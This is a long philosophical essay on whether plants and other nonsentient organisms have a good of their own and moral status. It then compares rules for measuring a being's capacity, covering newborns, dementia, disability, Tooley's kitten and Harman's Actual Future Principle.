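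Korsgaard's answer is that animals connect functional goods to final goods. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) takes an organism's function to be its own survival and reproduction. She thinks final goods came into the world when animals evolved, because animals pursue what is functionally good for them. Grass keeps a rabbit functioning as water keeps an oak functioning, but the rabbit also gets hungry and looks for grass. In a passage included in the Rewilding Institute's *Ethics of Wildlife Conservation, Part 3*, Korsgaard calls states like hunger "instinctive evaluative attitudes", which include desire and aversion, pleasure and pain, and fear and interest. She identifies an animal's good with its functioning well, which she regards as essentially the same thing as its life, rather than with pleasure. For Korsgaard, pleasure is partly a way of perceiving the good, which guides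 a healthy animal to what it needs, and partly an element of functioning well.

Korsgaard can break the circle because she adds consciousness to function. On her view, something is functionally good for a thing if it helps the thing work, and this functional good becomes a final good when a conscious being pursues it. Biocentrists can't use her solution, because an oak has at most a functional good, as an engine does, and Korsgaard gives moral standing only to sentient beings. Even the oak's function is in doubt. Some critics find it unscientific to say that a whole organism has a function, and Korsgaard answers that the function exists from the organism's own point of view, which came into existence as the conscious self evolved. It is hard to see how an oak could have a function in this sense if it has no point of view.

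### Is the circle vicious?

Circular reasoning is vicious when two claims have nothing to support them except each other. A biocentrist might argue that an oak has a good because its roots have functions, and that the roots have functions because what they do is good for the oak. This argument would explain neither the functions nor the good, and would give a sentientist no reason to change their mind.

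Moosavi and the life-form theorists avoid this mistake, because they don't claim that functions produce a good. Their account is still circular, though not viciously so, and it doesn't help us decide whether an oak has a good at all, which is the question that divides biocentrists from sentientists. It helps more with what an oak's good includes. If we grant that an oak has a good and that surviving is part of it, botanists can tell us a great deal about the rest, such as that compacted soil is bad for the tree because its roots need air. Someone ranking beings by function can use this knowledge to work out what would benefit each being, but they need some other way to decide which beings belong in the ranking.

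### Excellence, welfare and health

Even without the circle, functioning well might not be what a being's good is. The philosopher Wayne Sumner distinguishes a creature's welfare, which is how well its life is going for it, from its perfection, which is how good a specimen of its kind it is. He imagines someone who, at the end of their life, is proud of having developed their talents but wishes they had spent less effort on them and more time hanging out. This person is an excellent specimen of a human being, but their life could have gone better for them.

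Sumner thinks biocentrists have mistaken perfection for welfare. Attfield's account is the most obvious case, because it makes a plant's flourishing depend on developing the capacities of its kind. When we say nutrients are good for an oak, Sumner thinks we mean only that they help make it a fine oak. He thinks a theory of welfare has to explain what makes something good *for* the individual, and that the simplest explanation is the individual's own attitudes. He doesn't rule out an explanation without attitudes, but he thinks nobody has given one. Basl says an end is good for the organism because the end is the organism's own, but Sumner would want to know why that is enough, since a rock's weight is also its own.

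The philosopher Antoine Dussault thinks that Sumner's objection also applies to accounts based on natural selection. A honeybee's sting has the function of protecting the hive, and the bee typically dies after using it. A bee whose sting didn't work might live longer and suffer less, though she would be a worse specimen of a honeybee. Moosavi could answer that the sting benefits the hive or the other bees, since her argument needs only some of an organism's functions to benefit the organism itself. But then we can't tell what is good for a bee just by listing the functions of her parts, because we first have to work out which of those functions benefit her.

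Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, questions the contrast between excellence and what is good for someone, arguing that whatever is good of its kind is good because it is good for someone. A good hammer has to be heavy enough to drive a nail and light enough for a person to swing, so its excellence as a hammer is a way of being good for creatures with arms and hands. This is convincing for tools, but it doesn't show that an oak has a good of its own. By "someone" Korsgaard primarily means a human being or an animal, so if deep roots make for a good oak, we still have to ask whom they are good for. Biocentrists would answer that they are good for the oak, which is the claim Sumner wants them to defend.

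Dussault concedes that only sentient beings have welfare. But he thinks that when we say a plant functions well, we are talking about its health, not its perfection. The word "perfection" suggests virtue, and nobody thinks that a person counts morally because they could become more admirable. Health seems a better candidate, and it too can differ from welfare. Dussault imagines a person who is certain they don't want children and contracts a disease whose only effect is sterility. They are less healthy, but they may be better off because they no longer need contraception. Similarly, a honeybee with a working sting is healthy, even if using it will kill her.

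Biologists speak of healthy and diseased plants. Christopher Boorse uses this to argue against defining disease as harm to a creature's interests, since anyone who accepts that definition and thinks plants have no interests would have to deny that plants get sick. If Dussault is right, "nutrients are good for oaks" can be literally true without implying that oaks have welfare. He then suggests that the capacity to be more or less healthy might be enough to make something a candidate for moral consideration, because things can be good or bad for its health.

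Dussault's proposal handles the bee and the oak better than Attfield's does, but it doesn't avoid the dilemma about function. Some philosophers of medicine define health partly in terms of welfare or social values, and Dussault has to reject their definitions to keep health separate from welfare. He therefore needs a purely descriptive definition, and a critic can ask why health in that sense should be good for the oak, just as Moosavi asked why the effects that selection favored should be. Dussault acknowledges that he can't fully answer someone who insists that only beings with welfare are candidates for moral consideration. He thinks an answer would require a better understanding of what makes it reasonable to treat something with care and respect.

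## From having a good to having a claim to protection

Even if an oak has a good of its own, it may have no claim to protection. Basl explains in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* that some philosophers treat having interests as enough for moral status. Varner seems to argue this way, and so do Singer and Joel Feinberg, who must therefore deny that an oak has interests. Taylor and others hold that an oak could have a good that didn't matter morally, so they need a further argument that it does.

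### Three premises and a bacterium

Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, set out the steps from function to protection. They were writing about artificial organisms, whose functions might be uncertain, but most of their objections concern ordinary ones. They isolate three premises:

- *Evolutionary Teleology*: a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it.
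- *Prudential Functionalism*: an organism has an interest in functioning well, so functioning well is good for it.
- *Moral Prudentialism*: an organism's interests give rise to moral protections, meaning moral reasons to promote those interests, protect them or refrain from setting them back.

Evolutionary Teleology is the selected-effect account of function. Prudential Functionalism is the inference that Singer rejects and Basl accepts, and Moral Prudentialism is the moral premise that can't be established by botany. Douglas and colleagues say the second and third premises would each have significant support among philosophers. They think the problem comes from holding all three together.

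Natural selection shaped the ancestors of an ordinary bacterium, so the bacterium's traits have functions and it can function well or badly. If organisms have an interest in functioning well, the bacterium has one too. And if interests give rise to moral protections, people have a moral reason not to kill it with an antibiotic. Douglas and colleagues think most people would find this unacceptable, since it is common sense that we have no moral reason to spare bacteria. They call this the central problem with biocentrism. They add that most of us see nothing wrong with killing the bacteria on our skin, the weeds in our gardens or the flies at our windows. The flies are a less convincing example, because someone who thinks flies can feel may object to killing them without being a biocentrist.

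### Restricting the argument to higher organisms

A defender could try to exclude bacteria by limiting one premise to "higher organisms". Douglas and colleagues use this term for organisms that can plausibly have moral protections, such as conscious ones.

If Evolutionary Teleology were limited so that natural selection gave functions only to the traits of higher organisms, bacteria would have no functions, and the argument could not give them interests. Douglas and colleagues reject this limit because it would divide biology in an arbitrary place. An enzyme that repairs DNA would have a function in a dog but not in a bacterium, and no biologist would have a reason to draw that distinction.

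We could instead limit Prudential Functionalism to higher organisms. A bacterium could then function well or badly without having any interest in functioning well. But this concedes the sentientists' main point, that functioning well is not enough by itself to benefit a being. If the higher organisms are the conscious ones, functioning well benefits a being only if it is conscious.

Finally, we could limit Moral Prudentialism. Bacteria would have interests, but those interests would not give them significant moral protection. Biocentrists could still claim that every living thing has a good of its own, but not that every such good matters morally.

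Douglas and colleagues don't choose between the last two options. They say either would be a significant concession, because the argument would no longer apply to simple organisms. The concession is even greater for someone who wants to use function to decide which beings count. Higher organisms are defined as those that can plausibly have moral protections, so the restricted argument can't explain why a dog has them and a bacterium doesn't. At most, it could show what we should protect in a dog.

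### Xenophobia and brain death

Douglas and colleagues think the restricted argument also gives the wrong answers about what to protect. They find it plausible that one evolved function of the human brain is to produce xenophobia. Hostility to outsiders occurs in many cultures, and they suggest that selection probably favored it when human groups were competing intensely. If so, the argument implies that people have an interest in being xenophobic, and that others have a moral reason to protect or even promote their xenophobia.

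Douglas and colleagues cite no studies for this claim about selection, but their objection doesn't depend on its being true. Even if selection had favored xenophobia, we wouldn't think this gave us a reason to preserve it. A defender might say that there is such a reason but that the interests of the victims outweigh it. We can test this by imagining a xenophobe who lives alone on an island, will never meet a stranger, and loses his hostility in his sleep. There are no victims to consider, yet he doesn't seem to have lost anything worth protecting.

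Basl's definition of an end counts only what selection favored at the level of individual organisms, so it might exclude xenophobia if xenophobia spread because hostile groups defeated peaceful ones. But if it spread because hostile people left more children than their peaceful neighbors, it would be an end of individuals. A person's interest in being xenophobic would then depend on which of these happened in prehistory, which seems to have nothing to do with what is good for that person today.

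The other test concerns a brain-dead patient who had refused life support in advance. Life support would preserve some of the functions that selection gave his body, so the argument implies that he has an interest in receiving it. Douglas and colleagues think most people would deny that he has any interest in continuing to exist, unless perhaps he had previously wanted to be kept going in this state.

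A defender could reply that a brain-dead person is dead, so no organism is left to have interests. *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings*, by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, avoids this reply by describing an accident that leaves you permanently unconscious but still alive. The group expects most people to say that this life would have no value to them and that their relatives shouldn't make great sacrifices to prolong it. It concludes that being sentient is valuable and merely being alive isn't. This seems right about people, but a biocentrist can answer that experiences are part of a human being's good and not part of an oak's.

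Both tests target the selected-effect account, so another account of function might avoid them. On the organizational account, xenophobia has a function only if it helps to maintain the person who has it now. In a peaceful city it may not help, and then nobody has a reason to preserve it. But among warring clans it may help keep a person alive, and there it would have a function. As Basl points out, the account also allows groups to have ends of their own, so xenophobia might have a function in maintaining a clan even when it doesn't help any of the members.

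The organizational account does no better with the patient on life support. His heart still pumps blood to his kidneys, which clean the blood that reaches his heart. With a ventilator's help, his body maintains the organs that keep it alive. A defender might deny that a body on a ventilator is maintaining itself. But some fully conscious patients also depend on ventilators, and McShane observed that dependent people can be harmed as easily as anyone else.

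Defenders of the life-form account judge people by how human beings live when they flourish. They can say that thinking and choosing are central to a human life, and that a heartbeat is good for a person because it makes such a life possible. If so, the heartbeat of someone who will never think again does him no good. They can also respect his refusal of life support, because deciding how to live is part of what humans characteristically do. This answer is better than those of the other accounts, but it depends on ranking thought above circulation, as Aristotle did.

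Xenophobia is a harder case for the life-form account. A field guide to human beings could truthfully describe them as often hostile to strangers, and this hostility might fit together with other facts about human life, such as the need to defend food and children. Someone who denies that it is part of human flourishing may well be right, but they probably reached that conclusion by thinking about how people ought to treat each other. In that case, they aren't using the account of function to decide which dispositions to protect.

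### Taylor's case for inherent worth

Biocentrists can argue for Moral Prudentialism rather than assume it. In his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*, Taylor argued that every living thing has inherent worth. An organism with inherent worth deserves moral respect, so people should not harm it or interfere with it, other things being equal. He based this view on what he called the biocentric outlook, which consists of a set of beliefs about nature and the denial of human superiority that he used them to support.

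None of these beliefs is itself a claim that we owe anything to a tree. We can best understand them as a challenge to people who already think that every human being deserves respect, usually regardless of how clever or useful that person is. If a tree is also an individual with a good of its own, and humans aren't superior to it, Taylor can ask why the tree should deserve any less. A sentientist will answer that the tree can't feel anything. The biocentric outlook doesn't show that this difference is irrelevant, so Taylor's argument is unlikely to convince someone who already thinks that only feeling matters. It has more force against someone who ignores trees because they aren't human.

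Taylor proposed four rules for how humans should treat other organisms: don't harm them, don't interfere with them, don't betray their trust, and make up for any wrong done to them. None is absolute, and he added principles for resolving conflicts. His principle of self-defense lets people destroy organisms that endanger their lives, so a patient with bacterial pneumonia may take antibiotics. His principle of minimum wrong sometimes lets people put their less basic interests ahead of the basic interests of plants and animals, if they do as little wrong as possible. People building a path through a wood might have to choose a route that kills fewer trees, and they would then have to compensate for the damage.

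The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that this would be unworkable. Almost everything we do affects some living thing, so each of us would have hundreds of conflicting duties of compensation. She also found it incoherent that Taylor wanted us to consider human and nonhuman interests equally but thought that only humans have moral rights. Taylor could answer the practical objection by saying that a duty can exist even if it is hard to carry out. But if almost every action creates a duty to compensate some organism, people can no longer use these duties to decide what to do.

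### Small claims and large numbers

Biocentrists could give bacteria much weaker protection than Taylor does. Goodpaster's distinction between whether a being counts and how much it counts lets them say that a bacterium has a real claim, but one that almost any human interest outweighs. Most people know that it is fine to wash their hands, but this would be true whether a bacterium's life counted for very little or for nothing. It therefore doesn't justify Douglas and colleagues' confidence that we have no moral reason to spare bacteria.

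However, small claims can add up. Animal Ethics imagines a hospital whose ethics committee refuses to treat an animal with a bacterial infection because the treatment would kill so many bacteria. If each bacterium's life counts for a billionth as much as the animal's, two billion bacteria together have a claim twice as strong as the animal's, and the committee is right. A biocentrist who wants to treat the animal has to give each bacterium even less weight or deny that these claims add up in this way.

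Most biocentrists want to treat the patient, at least when the patient is human. Animal Ethics accuses them of mixing biocentrism with an unjustified preference for humans. If they appealed to sentience instead, the group argues, they would have to favor other sentient animals too, and their view would no longer strictly be biocentrism. A biocentrist can accept the point about animals. The rest of the objection is mostly about what to call the view, since one can consistently think that being alive is enough to count and that being sentient makes a being count for more.

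Basl first argued that an oak's interests could never outweigh ours, and later denied that they have any moral significance. *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (Basl 2014) uses the term "teleo interests" for the interests a being has because its parts and processes serve ends. Psychological interests depend on a capacity for attitudes, such as liking or minding something. Basl argued that legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over teleo interests, and he offered two cases in support.

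In one example, a person who doesn't want children has an operation to prevent it. This frustrates a teleo interest, since their reproductive organs will no longer work properly, but the operation is permissible. However, the person has consented, and people can waive even very strong claims of their own, so we can't infer that the teleo interest was weak. Basl recognized that the example might not convince everyone, because some people attach great importance to reproduction and because only a few teleo interests are at stake.

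In his other case, biologists want to grow a million trees and then destroy them to learn about the origins of plant life, and the experiment will have no bad side effects. Basl thinks this would be permissible even though it would frustrate an enormous number of teleo interests. This case has a complication too, because the trees would never have lived without the experiment. Basl admits that he has little to say to someone who thinks the experiment is wrong, because any thought experiment he offered would beg the question.

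Even if Basl is right about the million trees, he has shown only that our interests take priority over the trees' when they conflict. A biocentrist who gives trees a small claim can agree. The difference between a small claim and none matters when no psychological interest is at stake. Basl considered a case in which someone watches two chess computers play each other, doesn't care which one wins, and wonders whether to help one for its own sake. He replied that we aren't in that situation, because we have scientific and educational reasons for running such matches.

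The choice between the two oaks could easily be a case of this kind, since the people who use the path might not care which tree it destroys. Even a tiny difference between the trees' claims could then decide where the path should go. But if teleo interests have no weight at all, neither tree has a claim based on its functions, and ranking those functions can't help us choose between them.

### The last woman

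Imagining a case in which nobody else's interests are involved can help us find out whether a tree's interests have any weight. The philosopher Richard Sylvan did this with his "Last Man" thought experiment. The last man on Earth is about to die and is deciding whether to destroy all remaining nonsentient life. No person or animal will be left to miss it. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth* reports the intuition that careless destruction would be wrong even if we can't quite say why.

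In his 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl asked about artifacts instead. As Moosavi describes his cases, the last woman on Earth decides whether to shut down or destroy her remaining artifacts before she dies. Basl expects us to agree that she has no moral obligation to spare them, and Moosavi finds this plausible.

These cases bear on the oak because Basl thinks artifacts have interests too. According to Dunnington's review of Basl's book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, biocentrists must either give up the idea that oaks have interests or base those interests on selection. But people select corkscrews for opening bottles, so a corkscrew would have interests on the same basis. If having interests were enough for moral status, the last woman would owe something to her corkscrew. Basl concludes that interests of this kind don't give anything moral status, and that an oak therefore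 has none.

The two thought experiments seem to conflict, since many people think the last man should spare the trees and few think the last woman should spare her corkscrew. A biocentrist could take this as evidence that an oak's interests matter in a way that a corkscrew's don't. But the last man is destroying all nonsentient life at once, and we might object because whole species and forests would disappear, or because he is being careless. We would learn more about the oak's own claim by imagining that he wants to cut down one ordinary tree in a vast forest. I suspect opinions about that case would be much more divided.

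Moosavi objects that Basl hasn't explained why an artifact's interests carry no moral weight. The intuition that the last woman owes nothing to her corkscrew fits Basl's view that its interests don't matter, but it also fits the view that a corkscrew has no interests. Moosavi prefers the second view because she thinks that when a corkscrew works, it is the people using it who benefit. If she is right, we can't conclude anything about the oak from this case. She is also unconvinced by Basl's earlier argument that our psychological interests always take precedence, since it doesn't explain why even our weakest whims should outweigh a machine's interests.

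In 2014, Basl mentioned one possible explanation for why teleo interests have no moral weight. Some philosophers argue that these interests are only relative goods. On this view, water is good for an oak relative to the end of growing, just as dry powder is good for a bomb relative to the end of exploding, and neither fact bears on anyone's welfare. But Basl can't use this explanation in his later book without giving up his claim that oaks have a welfare.

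Basl could instead appeal to the capacity to care. In the 2014 paper, he imagined a being that feels the sensations we call painful but cannot mind them, and he argued that causing these sensations would not harm it. But he also thought that some things are good for us whether or not we care about them. For example, he thought that a man whose wife is secretly unfaithful has a worse life than a man whose wife is faithful, even if the first man doesn't care about her fidelity. Basl restricted goods like this to beings with certain mental capacities. He could similarly say that a being's interests matter morally only if it can care about something. This would explain why the last woman owes nothing to her corkscrew, but biocentrists would want an argument for it, since it excludes the oak for the same reason that sentientists do.

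Biocentrists might also stop trying to base moral status on welfare. Dunnington suggests this to avoid Basl's dilemma, and adds that a religious biocentrist could base moral status on God's having selected living things for a purpose. On either view, a corkscrew could have a welfare without having moral status. But anyone who ranks oaks by their functions would then have to explain why functioning at a higher level gives a tree a stronger claim, if the claim doesn't come from what is good for the tree.

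## Choosing the stage of life at which to measure capacity

Someone who can explain why functioning at a higher level gives a tree a stronger claim still has to decide when to measure how well it functions. An oak seedling makes very little sugar today, could make a great deal in sixty years, and might die next week. Philosophers have mostly argued about this choice for human fetuses, newborns, people with dementia, and people born with severe cognitive disabilities. They focus on mental capacities, but the same rules for choosing when to measure would work for a tree's capacity to make sugar.

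### Five rules and some invented scores

We can imagine measuring how much of one capacity a being has at every moment of its life. There are at least five ways to get a single score from those measurements or from other facts about the being. The last three came up in the choice between the two oaks.

- *Present capacity* is what the being can do now, whether or not it is doing it. A sleeping adult keeps her score.
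- *Highest capacity so far* is the most the being has ever been able to do, up to now. This score can rise but never fall.
- *Lifetime peak* is the most it can do at any point in its actual life, past or future. This score never changes, though nobody may know it until the end.
- *Potential* is the highest level its own nature still allows.
- *Species norm* is the typical level for healthy mature members of its species, whatever the individual is like.

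If c(t) is a being's capacity at time t, the first three rules use c(now), the maximum of c(t) up to now, and the maximum of c(t) up to death (the lifetime peak). Each of these is at least as high as the one before. Potential can be higher than the lifetime peak if a being dies young, or lower if its capacity has already peaked.

The scores in this table are invented. They measure the ability to make and carry out a plan, on a scale where an ordinary healthy adult human scores 80. The first newborn will grow up to be an ordinary adult. The second has a healthy brain but has an infection that nobody nearby can treat. The person with dementia used to be an unusually good planner.

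| | Present capacity | Highest so far | Lifetime peak | Potential | Species norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Newborn | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Newborn who will die within a week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Adult with advanced dementia | 5 | 90 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| Person with a severe congenital cognitive disability | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Adult dog | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

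The healthy adult is the only human here who outranks the dog under every rule. The dog outranks the first newborn on present capacity and highest capacity so far, but ranks below her on potential, lifetime peak and species norm. It outranks the dying newborn on those first two measures and on lifetime peak, and it outranks the person with the congenital disability on every measure except species norm. The person with dementia ranks last on potential but first on highest capacity so far and lifetime peak, ahead of the healthy adult. The two newborns differ only in their lifetime peaks.

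Some of these scores depend on further choices. If we counted the potential people were born with, rather than what they have left, the person with dementia would score 90 for potential too. If the second newborn were dying of a heart defect she was born with, we would have to decide whether the defect was part of her nature.

The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that anyone can say with certainty that a human being has the cognitive capacities of an animal. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan replies that a newly conscious fetus has lower capacities than an adult chimpanzee, and that the child surpasses the chimpanzee within a few years. Because the brain develops gradually, the child's capacities must be broadly comparable to the chimpanzee's at some point in between, and an injury or a genetic defect could stop development there. He grants that psychological capacity has many dimensions,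 which can't be shown in the single column of numbers used in an example like this one.

### What a being can do now, and what it could do once

Measuring present capacity is the easiest rule to justify, because its defenders don't have to explain why an ability a being lacks should matter. McMahan has often asked his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than to kill a squirrel. They mention self-consciousness, language, planning and free will, and he can't recall anyone answering that they are human. He thinks they are right to cite their mental capacities.

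Ranking by present capacity has unwelcome results for newborns and for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, tests the rule by asking when we may take one individual's organs to save several others. Many people who would allow this among rabbits would forbid it among humans. Lloyd thinks they would forbid it just as firmly if all the humans involved were newborns, or if all of them had severe cognitive impairments. If so, they aren't judging by present capacity. Lloyd reports that McMahan, in his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, accepted these unwelcome results in order to base the right not to be killed on a being's actual capacities.

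Measuring the highest capacity someone has had so far would protect the person with dementia. Harman (2020), in *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status*, describes two unconscious adults on life support. One was living a full life until a recent accident, and the other has never been conscious. If a procedure might wake either patient, we seem to have a much stronger reason to try it on the first. But Harman doesn't rely much on the example, and she admits that the first patient's brain may still store her memories, in which case the patients' present states also differ. We could also explain our reason without ranking the patients, since the first had plans and relationships to go back to.

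In an earlier paper, *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan noticed an asymmetry in how people think about gaining and losing capacities. If someone greatly enhanced a being's mind, we would think it had become a higher being. But when a person loses most of her mind to a stroke, we think something terrible has happened to her, not that she has become a lower being. He concluded that a being's place in the hierarchy depends on the highest capacities it actually achieves, "or perhaps that one ever has the potential to achieve". This is close to ranking by peak capacity, but he says it in passing while describing how people compare different forms of life. He doesn't argue that a past peak should strengthen a present claim.

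### Potential and Tooley's kitten

Neither rule so far gives a newborn a high score. Counting potential does, but it also gives a fetus a high score, which is why the best-known argument against it comes from the abortion debate. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) attacks what he calls the potentiality principle. Adult humans have some property that gives them a serious right to life. Under the principle, any organism that will acquire that property through normal development already has a right to life. Tooley thinks opponents of abortion need this principle, because the mental life of an early human fetus is no richer than that of an ape fetus.

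Tooley relies on a second principle, about starting and stopping processes. Suppose a process normally leads to an outcome that is its only morally significant result. Tooley holds that deliberately stopping the process is then no worse than deliberately not starting it, provided that the motives are the same and stopping it takes almost no effort. In his example, Jones wants Smith dead. Jones could shoot him, or he could notice that a bomb is about to kill Smith and gladly say nothing. Tooley sees no significant moral difference between the two.

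The argument against potential then goes as follows.

1. Imagine a chemical that makes a kitten grow into a cat with a humanlike brain, which can think and use language. The grown cat would have as serious a right to life as any adult human.
2. It wouldn't be seriously wrong to withhold the chemical from a newborn kitten and kill it instead.
3. Now suppose a kitten gets the injection by accident. Since stopping a process is no worse than not starting it, it wouldn't be seriously wrong to stop this one before the kitten can think, either with an antidote or by killing the kitten.
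4. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human fetus. The fetus has had its potential from the beginning, but Tooley thinks it makes no moral difference when a being acquires it.
5. So a fetus's potential doesn't make it seriously wrong to kill the fetus.

Tooley accepts the same conclusion about newborns, because he thinks a right to life requires a concept of oneself as a continuing subject of experiences.

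The third step is the weakest. The principle about stopping applies only when the outcome is all that matters, and someone who thinks potential matters morally will think that something important has already happened once the injection takes effect. They can refuse to apply the principle to the kitten without having to say anything strange about Jones and Smith. Tooley would say that this assumes the principle he is attacking, but he assumes it is false when he uses the example. The argument is then left with an intuition about an unfamiliar kind of animal, and people will disagree about whether it is fine to kill a kitten that would have learned to talk.

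Tooley's argument is also only against the claim that potential gives a being a right to life. He thinks a kitten can have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life. He sets aside the claim that a thing's value depends on the value of what it can become, because he thinks a right to life doesn't depend on how valuable a life is. Some people rank beings by value rather than rights, and they would need a different argument against potential.

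### Higher-order capacities

Defenders of potential often say that it comes in levels. A sleeping Spanish speaker can speak Spanish in a straightforward sense. A newborn can't, but she has the kind of brain that will let her learn. An embryo has no brain yet, but it is developing in a way that will produce one. *The Potential of the Human Embryo* (2007) describes the newborn as having first-order potential to be a person and the embryo as having second-order potential. On this analysis, the embryo's potential can support the same status as the newborn's only if it is active, preserves identity and is morally relevant. Roughly, the first two conditions mean that the embryo develops by itself instead of having outsiders build it into something else, and that the later person is the same individual as the embryo.

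Opponents of embryo research believe that embryos pass these tests. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo traced an unbroken path from himself back to an embryo conceived in 1939, and concluded that he and the embryo were the same organism. *The Potential of the Human Embryo* replies that an unbroken path isn't enough, because a desk put through a wood chipper also has an unbroken path to a pile of sawdust. It concludes that embryos have an intermediate status, too low to rule out research on them. But it also says that basing full status on personhood alone would exclude infants, and considers this a devastating objection. So one can think that potential matters and that a newborn's potential gives her much more status than an embryo's gives it.

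This distinction helps with only part of the kitten case. An ordinary kitten has no active potential to think, because the chemical has to come from outside. But once injected, the kitten will develop by itself and remain the same cat. Anyone who defends potential on these grounds should say that the injected kitten already has a serious claim. That may sound odd, but it isn't obviously worse than saying that a newborn has no serious claim.

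It is harder to say what counts as coming from outside. McMahan points out that a child who grows up without human company never develops normal mental capacities, yet we think she had the potential for them. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that people born with defective eyes had the potential to see. And if someone's brain lacks a chemical and we supply it, we think we are awakening a potential that was already there. It is hard to explain why grafting in new brain tissue would be different, and McMahan says he can't draw the line. The same problem arises with the oak seedling, which will never grow tall in deep shade unless a neighboring tree falls. The gap in the canopy could be like a child's schooling or like Tooley's injection.

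### What a being could have been

Measuring potential gives the person with a congenital disability a low score, because it includes only what she could develop from her own nature. Using the species norm gives her the same score as everyone else. Lloyd objects that it is hard to see why the abilities of other members of her species should matter more than her own. In his counterexample, a scientist edits human genes so that humanity splits into two groups, A-humans and B-humans, who can no longer have fertile children together. This makes them two species on one common definition. By coincidence, every A-human in the next generation is born with a severe, heritable cognitive impairment, as are a few B-humans. If status depends on what is typical of one's species, the impaired A-humans have a lower status than the impaired B-humans, though they are alike in every other way, which few people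 would accept.

Shelly Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) offers a way to protect both groups. As Lloyd explains, Kagan thinks that a being's status depends on its actual capacities, its potential, and its modal capacities, meaning the capacities it could have had. A woman who suffered brain damage in a car accident could easily have been a person today, meaning someone capable of rationality and self-consciousness. An A-human could have been one too, but for an unlikely mutation. Lloyd's dog Fido could have been one only if the world had been very different, for example if a common genetic therapy gave dogs humanlike minds. Modal capacities therefore come in degrees, depending on how much would have had to be different, and Fido's are very weak. If we added a sixth column to the table for modal capacities, the person with the congenital disability might score close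 to 80 and the dog only a little above 15.

The theory requires that someone with a genetic impairment could have been the same individual with different genes. Some philosophers deny this, but Kagan accepts it. Lloyd grants him the point and asks why it should matter what someone could have been. The best answer Lloyd can find is that bad luck shouldn't drastically reduce anyone's moral status. A woman who narrowly missed having ordinary capacities was unlucky, and it would be unfair for her to lose her status as well.

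Lloyd tests this answer with two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, and so is unluckier in Kagan's sense. But both are poor through no fault of their own, and we don't think anyone owes the first child more help. Lloyd suspects that near misses seem worse mainly because of how they feel. If Bill Gates came to your office and handed out hundred-dollar bills while you were out getting coffee, you would be annoyed. But if you were too stoical to mind, you would be no worse off than if he had never come.

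Good luck also poses a problem. Imagine that a genetic fluke gives a dog named Romulus the mind of an ordinary human. Kagan and Lloyd agree that Romulus should have the status his mind would give a human, even though he could very easily have been an ordinary dog. But if bad luck shouldn't lower a being's status very much, it isn't clear why good luck should raise it.

One might try to avoid these problems by dropping degrees, so that a being either could have had a capacity or couldn't. Lloyd replies with an imagined case in which a therapy makes dogs somewhat smarter, but a dog named Rover misses it because of a mix-up at the vet's. If nearly every dog gets the therapy, Rover clearly could have been smarter, and if the therapy is very rare, he couldn't have been. Somewhere in between, treating one more dog would suddenly raise the moral status of every untreated dog, which is hard to believe.

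Kagan could give up the appeal to luck and say that it simply matters how close a being came to being a person. Lloyd's examples wouldn't refute that view, but it would leave his original question unanswered. Lloyd prefers the view that all beings with a property such as sentience have the same status. A dog, a person with a severe disability, and everyone else in the table would then have equal status.

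### Killing a being before its peak

The lifetime peak is the only rule under which killing a being can lower its score for its whole life. The first newborn in the table scores 80 because she will grow up. If someone kills her tonight, she will never be able to plan anything, so her lifetime peak will be 1 and she will have ranked below a dog all along. Under this rule, no one can kill a newborn who scores 80, because a newborn who is killed never grows up to reach that peak.

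*Creation Ethics* (Harman 2000) accepts a conclusion of this sort about early fetuses, defined as fetuses that don't yet have any intrinsic property that could give them moral status. On one plausible view, these are fetuses that have never been conscious. According to Harman's Actual Future Principle, an early fetus that will become a person has some moral status, and one that will die as an early fetus has none. Harman imagines a woman named Katherine who thinks that an early abortion needs no moral justification, but also that a couple expecting a baby are right to love the fetus because it is the beginning of their child. These beliefs seem to conflict because nearly everyone assumes that two equally healthy fetuses at the same stage must have the same status, which Harman denies. On her principle, a woman who plans to give birth has a reason not to smoke for the sake of the fetus, while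 a woman who has an early abortion needs no justification.

Harman argues that a being's status now can depend on its future, strange as that may seem, because a thing's nature depends on all the intrinsic properties it ever has, not just those it has today. She contrasts her principle with one on which a fetus has status whenever the mother intends to give birth. On that principle, the fetus would gain and lose status from one day to the next if the mother kept changing her mind. On Harman's, its status never changes, because it has only one actual future. Status based on a being's lifetime peak never changes either, which may be the best reason to use that measure.

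Harman replies that people often have a good idea of what will happen, even though nobody can be sure. A woman who is still deciding whether to have an abortion shouldn't smoke, because she should be cautious when she doesn't know whether her fetus has moral status.

The most important objection is that "you just can't lose". If you have an abortion, the fetus turns out to be the kind of thing it is fine to abort, so the act seems to justify itself. Harman agrees that nobody does wrong simply by having an early abortion, which is the view she set out to defend. But she denies that the principle makes it wrong to abort the fetuses that survive. If a woman gives birth, her fetus had moral status all along. If she had chosen an abortion, the fetus would have had none, so the abortion would have been fine. It is a mistake to judge the abortion she didn't have by the status the fetus has because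 she didn't have it.

Harman later gave an independent argument for judging actions in this way. Alice has promised to meet Betty for a lunch that matters to Betty. Alice then learns that unless she sees a doctor at lunchtime, she may create a child who will suffer terribly for several months and die. She sees the doctor, and no such child ever exists. If Alice had begun by listing all beings with moral status and asking whether she would harm any of them, the child wouldn't have been on the list. She should ask first whether missing the appointment would harm anyone, and then whether that individual would have moral status if she missed it. In a lecture on the same subject, *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn’t Matter* (2024), Harman gives this as her answer to the charge that abortion is "self-justifying".

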